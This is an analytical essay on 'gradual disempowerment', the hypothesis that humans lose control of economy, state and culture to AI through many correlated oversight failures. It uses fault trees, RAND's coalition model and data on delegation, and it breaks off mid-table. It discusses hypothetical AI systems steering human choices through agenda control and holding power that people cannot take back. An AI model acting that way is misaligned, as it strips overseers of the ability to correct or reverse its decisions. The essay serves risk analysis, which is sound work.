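# Gradual disempowerment as a catastrophe that requires many correlated failures of oversight

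## What gradual disempowerment is and why it seems to need many failures

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could lose control of their societies to artificial intelligence (AI) little by little, as firms, governments and individuals hand over more of their work and decisions to it. This could happen without any machine seizing power or anyone intending the outcome. People would be left with very little influence over the economy, the state and their own culture, and no practical way to get it back. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) named the idea. A version of the paper, *Position*, appeared later that year at the International Conference on Machine Learning as a position paper, meaning one that argues for a view instead of reporting experiments.

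Gradual disempowerment applies to whole societies. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real-world chatbot use, uses the term "situational disempowerment" for cases where a single user comes away from an AI assistant with a distorted picture of reality or acts against their own values. This can happen to many people without anyone losing control of a government.

An obvious difficulty for the hypothesis is that societies have many overseers, meaning people and institutions able to check, refuse or reverse a decision delegated to an AI system. A manager can take a task back from the software, a regulator can forbid the arrangement, a court can strike it down, voters can remove the government that allowed it, and a newspaper can put pressure on any of them to act. If people lose control only when most of these overseers fail in most countries, and do not recover, then many things have to go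 wrong, which is usually improbable. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects on sociological grounds that these scenarios show a society sliding towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition", when we should expect conflict and resistance to change its course.

Gradual disempowerment seems to require many failures of oversight, but those failures may be correlated rather than separate accidents.

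### Where the idea came from

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, listed ways humanity could permanently lose its future. Among the slow ones, which he called "whimpers", he included evolutionary development that erodes our potential or even our core values. He thought this might take a long time, but that near-term choices could determine whether we end up on that path, and that the process might be impossible to stop once it had begun. Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, tied a similar worry to machine learning, which is much better at pursuing goals people can measure than goals they actually hold. In his story, police forces reduce complaints by suppressing them, companies raise profits by manipulating customers, and states that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. His phrase "correlated automation failure" comes from the other half of the essay, where automated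 systems break down together and suddenly. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, classified large-scale harms from AI by who is accountable for them, beginning with harms for which no one in particular is accountable. Their example is a "production web" of automated companies that trade with one another until the loop needs no human input. Kulveit and colleagues cite all of this work and mostly add breadth, treating the economy, culture and the state in a single argument. They also give an account of why these have served people until now.

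### The argument in six claims

Kulveit and colleagues use the word "alignment" for the degree to which a system gives people what they want, whether the system is an AI model or a national economy. In paraphrase, their argument runs:

1. Large societal systems such as markets and governments shape our collective future. At present they broadly produce outcomes that people want, but nothing in their nature guarantees this.
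2. Two things keep them aligned: what people deliberately do to steer them, and the systems' reliance on human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to rely less on people, both of these weaken, and the outcomes may drift away from what people want.
4. The systems already reward some outcomes that are bad for people. AI may chase those rewards more effectively than humans do.
5. The systems depend on one another, so trouble in one can make the others worse. A company can turn money into favourable regulation, for example, and then turn the regulation into more money.
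6. If the systems become misaligned, "especially in a correlated way", people will probably end up disempowered, unable to command resources or influence outcomes in any meaningful way. Taken far enough, they might be unable even to feed and protect themselves.

The claims about the present are the easiest to accept, partly because they don't assume that today's institutions are just. Kulveit and colleagues point out that states have seized property and revoked rights, and that ideologies have driven people to genocide. But they argue that even the worst of these systems depended on people to function, so people kept some influence over them, and a system that could not support basic human needs eventually collapsed. AI could remove both of these protections.

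The six claims don't require any AI system to misbehave. Each system could do exactly what its operator asked while the institution around it drifted. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent gradual disempowerment.

Gradual disempowerment also doesn't require people to get poorer, at least at first. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth and may grow richer, and growth figures look excellent throughout, but people's share of economic decisions shrinks towards zero. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a nominally rich economy, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Overseers are less likely to step in when disempowerment is relative, because most of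 them respond to visible harm and there may be very little of it.

Only the sixth claim moves from several drifting institutions to a humanity without influence, and the argument depends most on this step. Kulveit and colleagues call the outcome likely, but they don't calculate anything, and they give correlation only half a line. The objection that a long list of required failures is unlikely to happen in full holds more or less as stated if the drift in firms, governments and cultural life is uncorrelated, but strong correlation would remove most of the difficulty.

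### Explicit control and implicit alignment

The second claim contains the most original part of the argument, and it needs some unpacking.

Explicit control is what people do on purpose to steer an institution. Citizens vote and protest, consumers boycott companies, workers strike, and schools and critics promote some values over others. Implicit alignment is less visible. It exists when an institution serves people because it cannot run without their work, taxes or consent, even if nobody is trying to steer it.

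Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up about 70% of gross domestic product (GDP) in the United States, and that payments for labour have made up around 60% for over a century. So the economy consists mainly of people producing things for other people, and no one had to vote for it to work this way. You can reliably buy a coffee because you have money, and you have money because some employer needs your work.

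States depend on people in the same way. Kulveit told CBS News, in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, that states need citizens because citizens pay taxes and fight. Governments also need officials, and they need most people to obey most laws without coercion. Kulveit and colleagues follow Charles Tilly, a scholar of how states formed, in treating this dependence as a main reason states became more inclusive. A government that wants a skilled workforce and a motivated army has reason to provide schools and extend political rights. Even a dictatorship has to staff its security services with people, who can refuse orders.

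Culture has depended on people to carry and spread ideas, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with them. This protection was never very good, but it somewhat limited the damage. If AI systems can write, circulate and consume cultural material among themselves, an idea can survive without healthy people to carry it.

Kulveit and colleagues remark that implicit alignment is hard to appreciate because we have never seen its absence. This explains why people might overlook the mechanism, but it also means we have no clean case that shows how much would go wrong without it. The nearest example they offer is the rentier state, a country that lives on oil or similar revenue instead of taxing its citizens, and so has less need to listen to them. The comparison is suggestive but limited, because an oil state still needs people in its ministries and its army, and so has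 lost only part of its dependence on them.

The two mechanisms are also not fully separate. A strike is an act of explicit control, and it works because the employer needs the strikers. Governments respect election results partly because officials and soldiers might disobey a government that didn't. If people are needed less, several explicit checks could lose their force together, even though all of them formally remain in place. Kulveit and colleagues describe something close to this for democracies, where politicians still officially make the decisions but increasingly rely on AI systems to work out what to legislate, how to draft it and what the existing law is.

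### What counts as a failure

Delegation means handing a task or decision to an AI system, whether or not a human can check and reverse the result. An oversight failure happens when an overseer loses the ability or the will to check and reverse those results.

People can lose the ability simply by forgetting how to do the work. Margaret Mitchell, an AI researcher at Hugging Face, told CBS News that people who stop practising a skill because an AI agent does it for them lose the skill, and then have nobody to turn to when something breaks. People can also lose the will. The manager could still review the software's decisions, but reviewing takes time, rivals have stopped doing it, and the last few hundred decisions were fine.

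The word "failure" is a little misleading here, because often nothing has broken. CBS News illustrates this with an imaginary manufacturer, Hammer Co., whose owner likes her staff and does not want to replace them with robots. Then a competitor buys robots. Most customers want the cheapest hammer and don't care who made it, so she buys robots too rather than go out of business. The robots make good hammers, and by any normal standard she has run her company well, but she has also dismissed everyone who could have taken the work back. Kulveit and colleagues make the general point that individuals and institutions could bring about disempowerment entirely by "following their local incentives".

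In the "flash crash" of 2010, which Critch and Russell describe, trading algorithms from many different firms interacted so badly that they wiped over a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. Everyone could see that something had gone wrong, so people stepped in and reversed the damage. A sensible business decision doesn't prompt anyone to step in, because nothing seems to have gone wrong, and other firms probably have the same reasons to make it.

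Not every delegation to AI is an oversight failure. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, accept that individually reasonable decisions could add up to weaker institutions, but argue that delegation alone doesn't amount to disempowerment. People may still hold effective decision rights, have something to replace the AI system with, and keep institutions that can revise the arrangement. On their account, disempowerment becomes permanent only when there is also no realistic way to reverse it. They also don't think people have to supervise every automated action to stay in charge. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly argues that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. That seems right, since a society can automate its payroll and traffic lights and remain as self-governing as before.

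### One failure, every failure, or enough of them

How worrying a given failure is depends on how many others have to accompany it.

Under an any-failure condition, catastrophe follows if at least one safeguard fails. Old-fashioned Christmas lights work this way. One dead bulb darkens the whole string, so each added bulb makes the string more likely to go dark.

Under an all-failure condition, catastrophe happens only if every safeguard fails. For example, someone who sets three alarms for an early flight oversleeps only if none of them goes off, so an extra alarm can only help.

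A threshold condition lies in between, where catastrophe follows if enough safeguards fail. Suppose a hospital ward has ten nurses on its rota and needs at least three to stay open. It copes when two are ill, copes rather badly when seven are, and closes when eight are.

Gradual disempowerment seems to require many institutions to fail together, rather than just one. This is an interpretation of Kulveit and colleagues' argument, since they never say how many would have to fail. They consider the objection that societal systems keep one another in check, as when states regulate markets or culture influences governments, so that a working system could correct a failing one. They reply that influence between systems can do harm as easily as good, and that similar incentives push on each system. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), a speculative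 paper set around 2049, makes the point more directly. It argues that the mechanisms it describes would stay contained if each acted in a single domain, but are dangerous because they act on the economy, culture and government at the same time. Still, assuming that every institution must fail probably understates the risk, because one surviving institution, such as a newspaper that still checked its facts, would not be enough to restore human control.

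The chance of many failures at once then depends heavily on whether the failures are independent. Two failures are independent when the occurrence of one does not change the chance of the other. Here, failures are correlated when they happen together more often than they would if they were independent. If the ten nurses fall ill only from unrelated complaints, eight absences in the same week will almost never happen. Suppose instead that they all eat in one canteen and it serves bad chicken. Each nurse might take no more sick days over the year than before, but the ward could still close because those days now fall in the same week. The canteen is a common cause, a single condition that raises the chance of many failures at once. Failures can also cluster because one leads to another, as when nurses catch flu from each other. The argument about gradual disempowerment involves both mechanisms.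 The incentive to automate is a common cause that affects many institutions at once, while the claim that misalignment in one system worsens it in others describes one failure leading to another.

Sienicki and Sienicki warn against assuming that safeguards against AI catastrophe are independent. Safeguards that share infrastructure, institutions, information, AI models or technical assumptions can fail together, so counting them tells you little. Their warning is mainly about sudden catastrophes, and they give no probabilities. It is a good reason not to assume independence, but it doesn't show that the correlation between firms, governments and cultural institutions is strong, and Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate its strength either.

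## Deciding which institutions would have to fail, and whether all of them must

Suppose a city council hands its housing-benefit decisions to an AI system and dismisses the staff who made them. The system decides badly. Tenants appeal, and a court orders the council to reconsider. Meanwhile, a charity covers some of the rent, and a neighbouring city that kept its own staff lends a few of them. The voters may well replace the council at the next election. Some tenants will never get back what they lost, but the city still governs itself.

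One bad decision usually isn't enough for a catastrophe because other institutions respond to it. They can reverse it, as the court did, or make up for it, as the charity did. In markets, they can offer an alternative. If one bank's automated lending works badly, customers can borrow from another bank whose staff still deal with them directly. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* argues that control exists at different levels, and that losing it at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. For example, voters still had control of the council when it lost control of its benefit decisions.

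All of this depends on the other institutions still being able and willing to act. A single decision could be enough only if it also disabled them.

### Decisions that might suffice alone

Fully automating the security forces is probably the strongest candidate for a single change that could weaken courts, legislatures and electorates together, even while all of them kept operating. Courts and parliaments have very little armed force of their own, and a government with an automated army and police force would no longer have to worry that soldiers or officers might refuse to help it defy them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control over military systems may decline so subtly that nobody detects the loss before human authority has gone. The paper also calls for a formal framework that defines gradual disempowerment in military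 settings. Without one, it would be hard to say when disempowerment had occurred in an army.

Still, if one country automated its army, others might keep human soldiers. If the automated forces answer to a small group of people, the result is a dictatorship, which is terrible but different from humanity as a whole losing influence to AI systems. Full automation would also take many decisions over many years. A legislature would have to fund it, generals would have to accept it, and courts would have to allow it, so several overseers would have to pass up chances to stop it before the last soldier left.

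Irrevocable property rights for AI systems raise a similar problem. If AI systems could irrevocably own land, power stations and data centres, their holdings could keep growing for as long as they earned more than they spent. People could still vote, but their votes could not affect this property. But a legislature can't make a right irrevocable just by saying so in a statute. A later legislature can repeal the statute, and governments have seized property from owners with valid legal title before. The right becomes irrevocable in practice only when legislatures, courts and police are all unable or unwilling to take the property back. Anyone who describes the right as irrevocable is therefore already assuming most of the failures that the decision to grant it was supposed to cause.

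Neither decision seems enough to cause disempowerment worldwide, although automating the security forces might be enough within one country. Both matter far more than automating housing benefit, because they remove other overseers' means of acting. Counting every failure equally would hide this difference.

### Writing the catastrophe as a logical condition

People who disagree about AI catastrophe often disagree about whether many things must go wrong or only one. The EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* names these two positions. In a conjunctive model, several conditions must all hold, so the disaster can't be more probable than the least probable condition. In a disjunctive model, any one of several conditions is enough, so the disaster is at least as probable as the most probable condition. Joseph Carlsmith models existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI as requiring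 six conditions, while Nate Soares models the risk from artificial general intelligence as a set of conditions, any of which could cause catastrophe. Gradual disempowerment doesn't need AI systems that seek power, so Carlsmith's conditions don't apply to it, but we can still ask whether it requires many failures or only one.

Knowing that a disaster has many necessary conditions doesn't tell us how worried to be. If it has ten, and each is 99% likely given the ones before it, the disaster is still about 90% likely. Whether all the conditions must hold also depends on which outcome you describe. If a good future requires three things, the absence of any one of them is enough for a bad future. As a post on the EA Forum notes, models that require every condition and models that require only one are both simplifications, since a disaster might happen if A and B are both true, or if C is. Gradual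 disempowerment probably has a mixed form like this. It may require many ordinary overseers to fail, or fewer if one of them is the army.

Engineers handle such mixtures with fault trees, which start from an unwanted outcome and work backwards to the failures that could produce it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper, traces the method to the nuclear industry. It also describes event trees, which start from an initiating event, such as a reactor losing its coolant, and follow what happens as each safety system works or fails. A fault tree suits gradual disempowerment better because there may be no initiating event.

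The branches of a fault tree meet at logic gates. According to IEEE's introduction *Fault Tree Analysis*, an OR gate signals failure if any of its inputs fails, and an AND gate only if all of them fail. *BFL* (2022), a paper on reasoning about fault trees, also includes voting gates, the usual way to require at least k failures out of N. These gates correspond to the any-failure, all-failure and threshold conditions.

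A minimal cut set is a set of failures that is enough to cause the outcome, but no longer enough if any one of them is removed. A fault tree can have many minimal cut sets of different sizes, and a set with only one member is a single point of failure. *Minimal Cut Set Approach*, a glossary entry from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, includes human failures as well as component failures, so a regulator's failure to read reports belongs in the tree as much as a jammed valve does.

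In a simple example, each of the three domains in Kulveit and colleagues' argument has two safeguards. Managers and regulators protect the economy, courts and electorates protect the state, and newspapers and schools protect culture. A domain falls only if both its safeguards fail.

If catastrophe requires all three domains to fail, there is one minimal cut set, and it contains all six failures. If the failure of any two domains is enough, there are three minimal cut sets of four failures each, one for each pair of domains.

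We can also ask what would be enough to prevent the catastrophe. *BFL* defines a minimal path set as a smallest set of parts that guarantees safety if those parts keep working. The same example gives these results:

| Catastrophe follows if | Minimal cut sets | Minimal path sets |
|---|---|---|
| All three domains fall | 1 set of 6 failures | 6 sets of 1 working safeguard |
| Any two domains fall | 3 sets of 4 failures | 12 sets of 2 working safeguards |
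| Any one domain falls | 3 sets of 2 failures | 8 sets of 3 working safeguards |

The top row is a good reason to doubt that literally all the institutions must fail. If they must, any single working safeguard prevents the catastrophe. Schools alone could prevent it after managers, regulators, courts, electorates and newspapers had all failed, which seems unlikely. If any two domains are enough for catastrophe, safety requires working safeguards in at least two different domains, a condition that is still lenient but easier to believe.

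These numbers assume that no safeguard protects two domains. Suppose instead that managers and courts protect the economy, while courts and electorates protect the state. Then both domains would lose their protection after three failures, but an analyst who counted the courts twice would think that four were necessary.

Simple trees of this kind also leave out time. The failures can begin at different times, and gradual disempowerment could take decades. The requirement for six failures is therefore easier to meet than it sounds, provided that each one remains unrepaired until the last occurs.

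### What counts as one institution

The example counts "courts" as one safeguard, but it could have counted every court in the world separately. This choice can change the answer a lot.

Suppose a country has one financial regulator, and there is a 20% chance that it stops effectively checking AI-run lending. An analyst then counts the regulator's ten regional offices separately, gives each the same 20% chance of failing, and requires all ten to fail. Multiplying these chances gives about one in ten million, even though nothing in the country has changed. The offices share a minister, budget and handbook, so if one stops checking, the others have probably stopped too. The chance that all ten fail is therefore still close to 20%.

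The same mistake can make a catastrophe look almost certain. If the failure of any one office were enough to cause it, treating the ten as independent would put its chance at 89%. Someone could therefore make gradual disempowerment look nearly impossible or nearly inevitable by choosing how finely to divide the institutions.

Firms are an obvious unit to count, because they make many of the decisions to delegate. But there are millions of them, and most could fail without affecting anyone's control over society. Firms in one sector also tend to have similar customers, suppliers and regulators, so treating each as a separate safeguard risks the regional-office mistake. Counting sectors instead avoids some of these problems, but no single body can refuse an arrangement on behalf of a whole sector.

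Countries are a reasonable unit for counting failures of the state and of much of the economy, because they have armies, courts and legislatures and can forbid what their firms would otherwise do. They are less suitable for culture, which crosses borders easily. The domains that Kulveit and colleagues use help explain the argument but are too coarse for counting failures. Nobody is in charge of culture, and the economy could stop serving people in one country while still serving them in another.

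A workable rule is to count two overseers separately only if one could realistically give in and the other then refuse. The courts of France and Brazil probably pass this test, while the regional offices don't. The rule seems to favour counting the main institutions of each large country and weighting them by influence. Without weights, Luxembourg would count for as much as the United States. Two overseers that pass the test may still be correlated, so counting them separately doesn't justify multiplying their probabilities of failure as if they were independent.

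### Whether a shrinking holdout is still a safeguard

A holdout is a firm, state or community that keeps human control while its rivals give it up. Suppose a holdout group of countries produces 10% of world output and grows by 2% a year, while the rest of the world automates and grows by 10%. After 30 years, none of the holdout's own overseers has failed and it is about 80% richer, but it produces only about 1% of world output.

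If the catastrophe required literally every institution to fail, this holdout would have prevented it, even if everybody outside had lost all influence. That seems wrong, but it would also be wrong to call the holdout's citizens disempowered when they still run their schools, courts and towns. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* treats control as relative to who holds it and to the level at which they hold it. On that view, the people of the holdout could control their own affairs while humanity as a whole had very little say over most of the world's resources.

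Even their local control might not last. The same paper argues that anyone in control needs "requisite variety", meaning enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way of their goals. A country with 1% of world output may lack that capacity if a much larger neighbour wants its water. The Amish have kept their communities free of private cars for generations, but a much larger society tolerates and protects them, and they have had very little effect on car use elsewhere in the United States.

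A holdout should probably count as a safeguard if it can still help people outside it. It might make a component that the rest of the world needs, which would let it bargain. Or it might have people who know how to run a court or a power grid without AI and could teach others. If competition shrinks the holdout until it can do neither, its survival still benefits its inhabitants but no longer protects the rest of humanity.

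### The RAND model of human agency

Cut sets describe each overseer as either working or failed, but real institutions often lose influence gradually, as when software chooses what a committee votes on. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, RAND, April 2026) describes this gradual loss mathematically.

Moon and Boudreaux start from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make collective decisions. A coalition is any set of members of the group. In standard usage, a coalition is decisive if it gets its way whenever its members agree, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would stop being decisive without any one of its members. *Impossibility in Belief Merging* (2016), a paper in the same mathematical tradition, defines a dictator as the only member of a decisive coalition.

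In a five-person hiring committee that decides by majority vote, any three members can settle the matter, so there are ten minimal coalitions of three. Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics for tracking such a group over time: how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal coalitions are, and who belongs to them. They also identify three pathways by which AI could reduce human agency, each of which the committee can illustrate.

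In human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part in decisions. If automation reduces the committee to three people, any two can decide. If it leaves one manager in charge, she becomes a dictator, at least over hiring. The minimal coalitions shrink from three people to two and then to one.

AI enfranchisement happens when AI systems become members of the deciding group. Suppose the company gives the committee's five seats to AI systems one at a time. The number of minimal coalitions made up entirely of people falls from ten to four, then to one, then to none. By then AI systems hold three seats, and when all three agree, they can decide without the two remaining people. Minimal coalitions have three members throughout, so an observer who tracked only their size would miss the change.

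Agenda control is harder to see. All five members are still people, but an AI system reduces 400 applicants to a shortlist of four, and the committee can choose only among those. Counting the human members would not reveal the AI system's influence. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview about the model, Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the mechanisms, because people wouldn't know which options they had lost. As warning signs, he suggests looking at how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks an AI system handles.

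The model has a terminal state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. Assuming that extra supporters never weaken a coalition, every decisive coalition must then contain this one, so people outside it can support a decision but can never settle one without it. Boudreaux, like Kulveit and colleagues, thinks society could approach this state through many individually sensible delegations, so he and Moon recommend tracking over time who belongs to decisive coalitions.

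The approach assumes that an analyst can identify the members of a deciding group and the options before it, and can treat an AI system as a member with a position of its own. These assumptions fit committees and legislatures fairly well, but they fit markets and culture less easily, because nobody votes on the average wage or on what people find funny. Coalition membership can also be unclear. Soldiers don't vote on government policy, but if a government needs their obedience, they are in effect members of every coalition that relies on force. Automating the army would remove them from all those coalitions at once, and the analyst would miss this unless the model already counted them as members.

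The definition of the terminal state also specifies how concentrated power is, but not who holds it. A human dictator would satisfy it. So would a village that required everyone's consent for every decision, since its only minimal coalition is the whole village. We have to look at who is in the coalition to distinguish these cases from the one Boudreaux has in mind, where AI systems are in control. Even if we could measure coalitions perfectly, we would need separate evidence to determine how likely the terminal state is, and whether lost agency in one institution makes losses elsewhere more likely.

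The words "for all choices" matter most when choosing a condition. People could lose the ability to recover their influence long before one coalition controlled everything. In the interview with RAND, Boudreaux says the end state would be hard to reverse because AI systems would have to agree to hand power back, people might no longer have the skills to take over, and removing AI from so many decisions would be costly and complex. At least the last two reasons could apply while people still controlled some choices. For example, people might still choose their mayors in a country that could not run its power grid without AI.

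### The requirement that nobody can restore control

In their failure-mode analysis of October 2026, Sienicki and Sienicki break the gradual pathway into three steps: people transfer important authority to AI systems, meaningful human agency erodes, and realistic ways of restoring it disappear. They count the loss of influence as permanent only if the last step occurs. Each step needs its own argument, and blocking an essential one reduces the risk from that pathway, although other pathways may remain open.

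The analysis distinguishes how much influence people have at a given time, on a rough scale from 0 to 1, from the probability that they will avoid losing it permanently. A country under military occupation might score very low on the first and fairly high on the second, if the occupation is likely to end. Gradual disempowerment could produce the opposite pattern for a while, with people still having plenty of influence but losing the skills and institutions they need to keep it.

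Sienicki and Sienicki say that a long period without recovery from civilisational collapse doesn't prove that recovery is impossible. The same is true of gradual disempowerment. Its permanence would be hard to establish, because an observer living through it would see only that nobody had yet managed to reverse it.

They also divide existential outcomes into those that involve a civilisation-scale catastrophe, such as a global breakdown, and those that don't. The total probability is the sum of the two. Gradual disempowerment may fall in the second group, so an assessment that covers only what happens after a catastrophe would implicitly give it a probability of zero.

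Once restoration is included, the catastrophe requires both that enough overseers fail and that nobody can realistically restore them. Restoring human control might require courts to order it, officials to carry it out and skilled workers to take over from the AI systems, and these may be the same people and institutions whose failure started the problem. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly note that the same institutions may support both prevention and recovery. Adding failed restoration to each cut set as one more failure, and multiplying by an independent chance that it happens, would therefore repeat the regional-office mistake.

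### Why a threshold fits best

The condition for catastrophe should be a threshold of institutional failures, somewhere between one failure and all of them. One failure is too few, because institutions often reverse or absorb each other's bad decisions. If every institution had to fail, a single isolated safeguard or tiny holdout would be enough to rule out a catastrophe, whatever happened to everyone else. A threshold allows institutions to compensate for each other's failures up to a point, after which the remaining overseers may be too weak to help. It also covers a world in which people keep a good deal of local control but have lost any realistic influence over the whole.

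An estimate of the probability that every overseer fails is still useful as a lower bound on the risk, because if all of them fail, then enough have failed to cross any threshold. The bound holds provided that both probabilities cover the same overseers and rest on the same assumptions about restoration.

The obvious weakness of a threshold is that nobody knows where it is. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out that Kulveit and colleagues count finding such tipping points among their research priorities. Until someone finds one, a sceptic can say that 95% of overseers would have to fail, and a more worried person can say 40%, without either making an obvious mistake.

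A less arbitrary definition, based on the restoration requirement, puts the threshold at the point where the overseers that still work can no longer repair the ones that don't, even with time and help from any remaining holdouts. That point depends on which overseers fail as well as how many. A society might recover from the failure of eight of its ten main overseers if the remaining two are its courts and a human-staffed army, but it might not recover from losing only those two. The condition is therefore better expressed as a list of cut sets, meaning combinations of failures that would prevent recovery, than as a count. The smallest sets deserve particular attention because they need the fewest failures.

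## Measuring how much has been delegated in the economy, the state and culture

How close a country is to such a threshold depends on how much its institutions have delegated to AI systems and, more importantly, on how much they could still take back. There is plenty of data on how much has been delegated but very little on how much of it could be reversed.

### Using AI without losing the power to reverse its decisions

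Suppose two insurance companies both let an AI system decide every claim. At the first, staff reread a sample of the decisions each week and overturn some of them. If the system broke, they could handle claims by hand, though slowly. The second company sends all the AI's decisions to one employee, who approves 2,000 a day and has never handled a claim herself. A survey of AI adoption would show the same level of adoption at both companies, but oversight has failed only at the second.

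Two of the warning signs that Boudreaux suggested would help to tell them apart: how often people overrule the system and how long they have for each decision. A third sign, whether anyone can still do the work unaided, would also help.

Override rates are hard to interpret alone. If reviewers overturn 1% of decisions, the system may be right 99% of the time, or it may be wrong 5% of the time while reviewers catch one error in five. Airports address this problem with software that inserts images of guns and knives into X-ray scans of ordinary luggage, and supervisors count how many the screeners catch. An insurer could similarly plant bad decisions among its claims. When the override rate falls, the system has probably improved if reviewers still catch the planted errors, but reviewers have probably stopped checking if they miss more of them.

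Time per review is easier to collect. The employee at the second insurer has about 14 seconds for each claim in an eight-hour day, so her approval is a formality regardless of her job description. A long review time is weaker evidence of real review, because a file may wait in a queue for a week and then get only 14 seconds of attention.

The ability to do the work unaided can decline while the other two signs still look healthy. Reviewers who learned the job before the system arrived may keep catching its errors for years, hiding the problem until they retire. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) describes a position paper in which Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi extend Mitchell's warning about lost skills to the skills people need to supervise AI systems. They add that users who are constantly asked to approve an AI agent's actions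 may pay less attention to each request. Both claims seem plausible, but they are arguments rather than measurements. The most direct test would be to switch the system off for a day and see how much of the work the staff can do.

### The economy

The two shares of American GDP mentioned earlier, about 60% for labour and about 70% for consumer spending, indicate how much the economy depends on people. (They can't be added together, because the first is a share of income and the second a share of spending.) Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make the economy depend less on people both as workers and as consumers, since workers who lose their wages also have less to spend.

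People could also lose influence while keeping their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues point to firms that let AI systems decide whom to hire, what to invest in and which suppliers to use, and to consumers who buy what an algorithm recommends. They also describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and individuals stop paying for training in a skill because they expect AI to take it over. The skill then becomes scarce before AI can do the work, which adds another reason to automate.

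The two GDP shares would be poor warning signs of this. Consumer spending could stay at 70% of GDP after labour's share had collapsed, if the government taxed AI profits and paid the money out to citizens. People would still influence what shops sell, but they would depend on the government for the money. The shares also don't reflect who makes decisions. If a bank's loan officers began signing whatever the software recommends, the bank would still pay the same wages.

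Wages might even rise while gradual disempowerment is under way. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified model, inspired by Korinek and Suh's simulations, in which wages grow during the early stages of automation and collapse before it is complete. A decade of rising wages therefore wouldn't rule out gradual disempowerment, though it wouldn't be evidence for it either.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. No public statistics seem to track any of these over time yet. Instead, we have surveys of adoption, companies' reports about themselves, and studies of particular workplaces.

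In one of the larger surveys, by the consultancy McKinsey, 40% of respondents from organisations with annual revenues above $1 billion reported scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). These agents are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence. Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%.

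Even the organisations that are scaling agents use them in only some of their work. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* breaks the same survey down by business function. Of its 1,719 respondents in 97 countries, 12% reported scaling agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing. Since 36% of respondents came from the large organisations, a rough weighting gives about 28% scaling agents somewhere, so fewer than half of those would be doing so in IT, the most common function. These figures are far from describing an economy that runs without people. They also depend on what respondents believe about their employers, and "scaling" could describe either of the two insurers.

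Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes a figure that comes closer to measuring who directs the work. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it put the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. The rise is very fast, but an AI developer is a very atypical employer. People still supervise the work that Claude leads, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. The figure measures how much the company has delegated, but it is little evidence of whether its staff could take the work back.

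Armstrong and Shah (2026) studied more ordinary employers. For *Humans in the Loop*, they interviewed technical leaders, managers and workers at more than twenty companies in healthcare, retail, finance and manufacturing. The research had funding from Google and the Siegel Family Endowment. Wherever these companies used generative AI, people moved from doing a task to supervising it. Some customer service representatives, for instance, now oversee a bot's conversation with a customer instead of talking to the customer themselves. Armstrong and Shah compare this to machinists who once operated a mill by hand and now watch it run a program.

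Armstrong and Shah note that operators who supervise automated systems in nuclear plants and aircraft tend to have interesting, well-paid work, while people who mind factory machines are often paid less. They see the same range emerging with generative AI. Some workers do the skilled work of interpreting results and sorting out problems, while others do the tedious job of reviewing whatever the system has produced. Routine reviewing seems much more likely to become a formality.

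Armstrong and Shah found no consistent effect on the skills that jobs require. Some applications reduced them, while others needed as much expertise as before or more. They also found that employers chose quite different ways to use the same technology, and concluded that managers have a lot of discretion. This is mild evidence against the idea that the technology automatically leads to delegation, though these were early experiments and the pressure to copy rivals may grow.

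### Code review at a software company

Researchers can probably measure oversight better in software than in any other part of the economy, because programmers' tools record who approved what. A programmer who wants to change a shared program submits a pull request, which a colleague usually reviews before the change is merged into the program. The colleague can comment, ask for changes or refuse, so each review is a small act of oversight.

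*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer announced that engineers should use AI to double their output within twelve months, and chose merged pull requests per engineer as the measure. The company provided records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

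He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had not changed. If a developer's output rose by 30% while the coworkers' output rose by 10%, the method would credit AI with roughly the remaining 20%. Comparing AI users directly with non-users would have been misleading, because the early adopters were already unusually productive. Economists call this method a staggered difference-in-differences design, where "staggered" means that people adopted AI at different times.

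By April 2026, pull requests per active developer had risen 2.09-fold, but not all of this was due to AI. The main estimate by He and colleagues, which removes company-wide changes in each month, is a 1.46-fold increase at the level of AI use developers had reached by then. Developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it, so the size of the effect remains uncertain. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so the increase did not come just from splitting the same work into smaller pull requests.

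For anyone interested in oversight, the more important changes happened in review:

| Measure at the company | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
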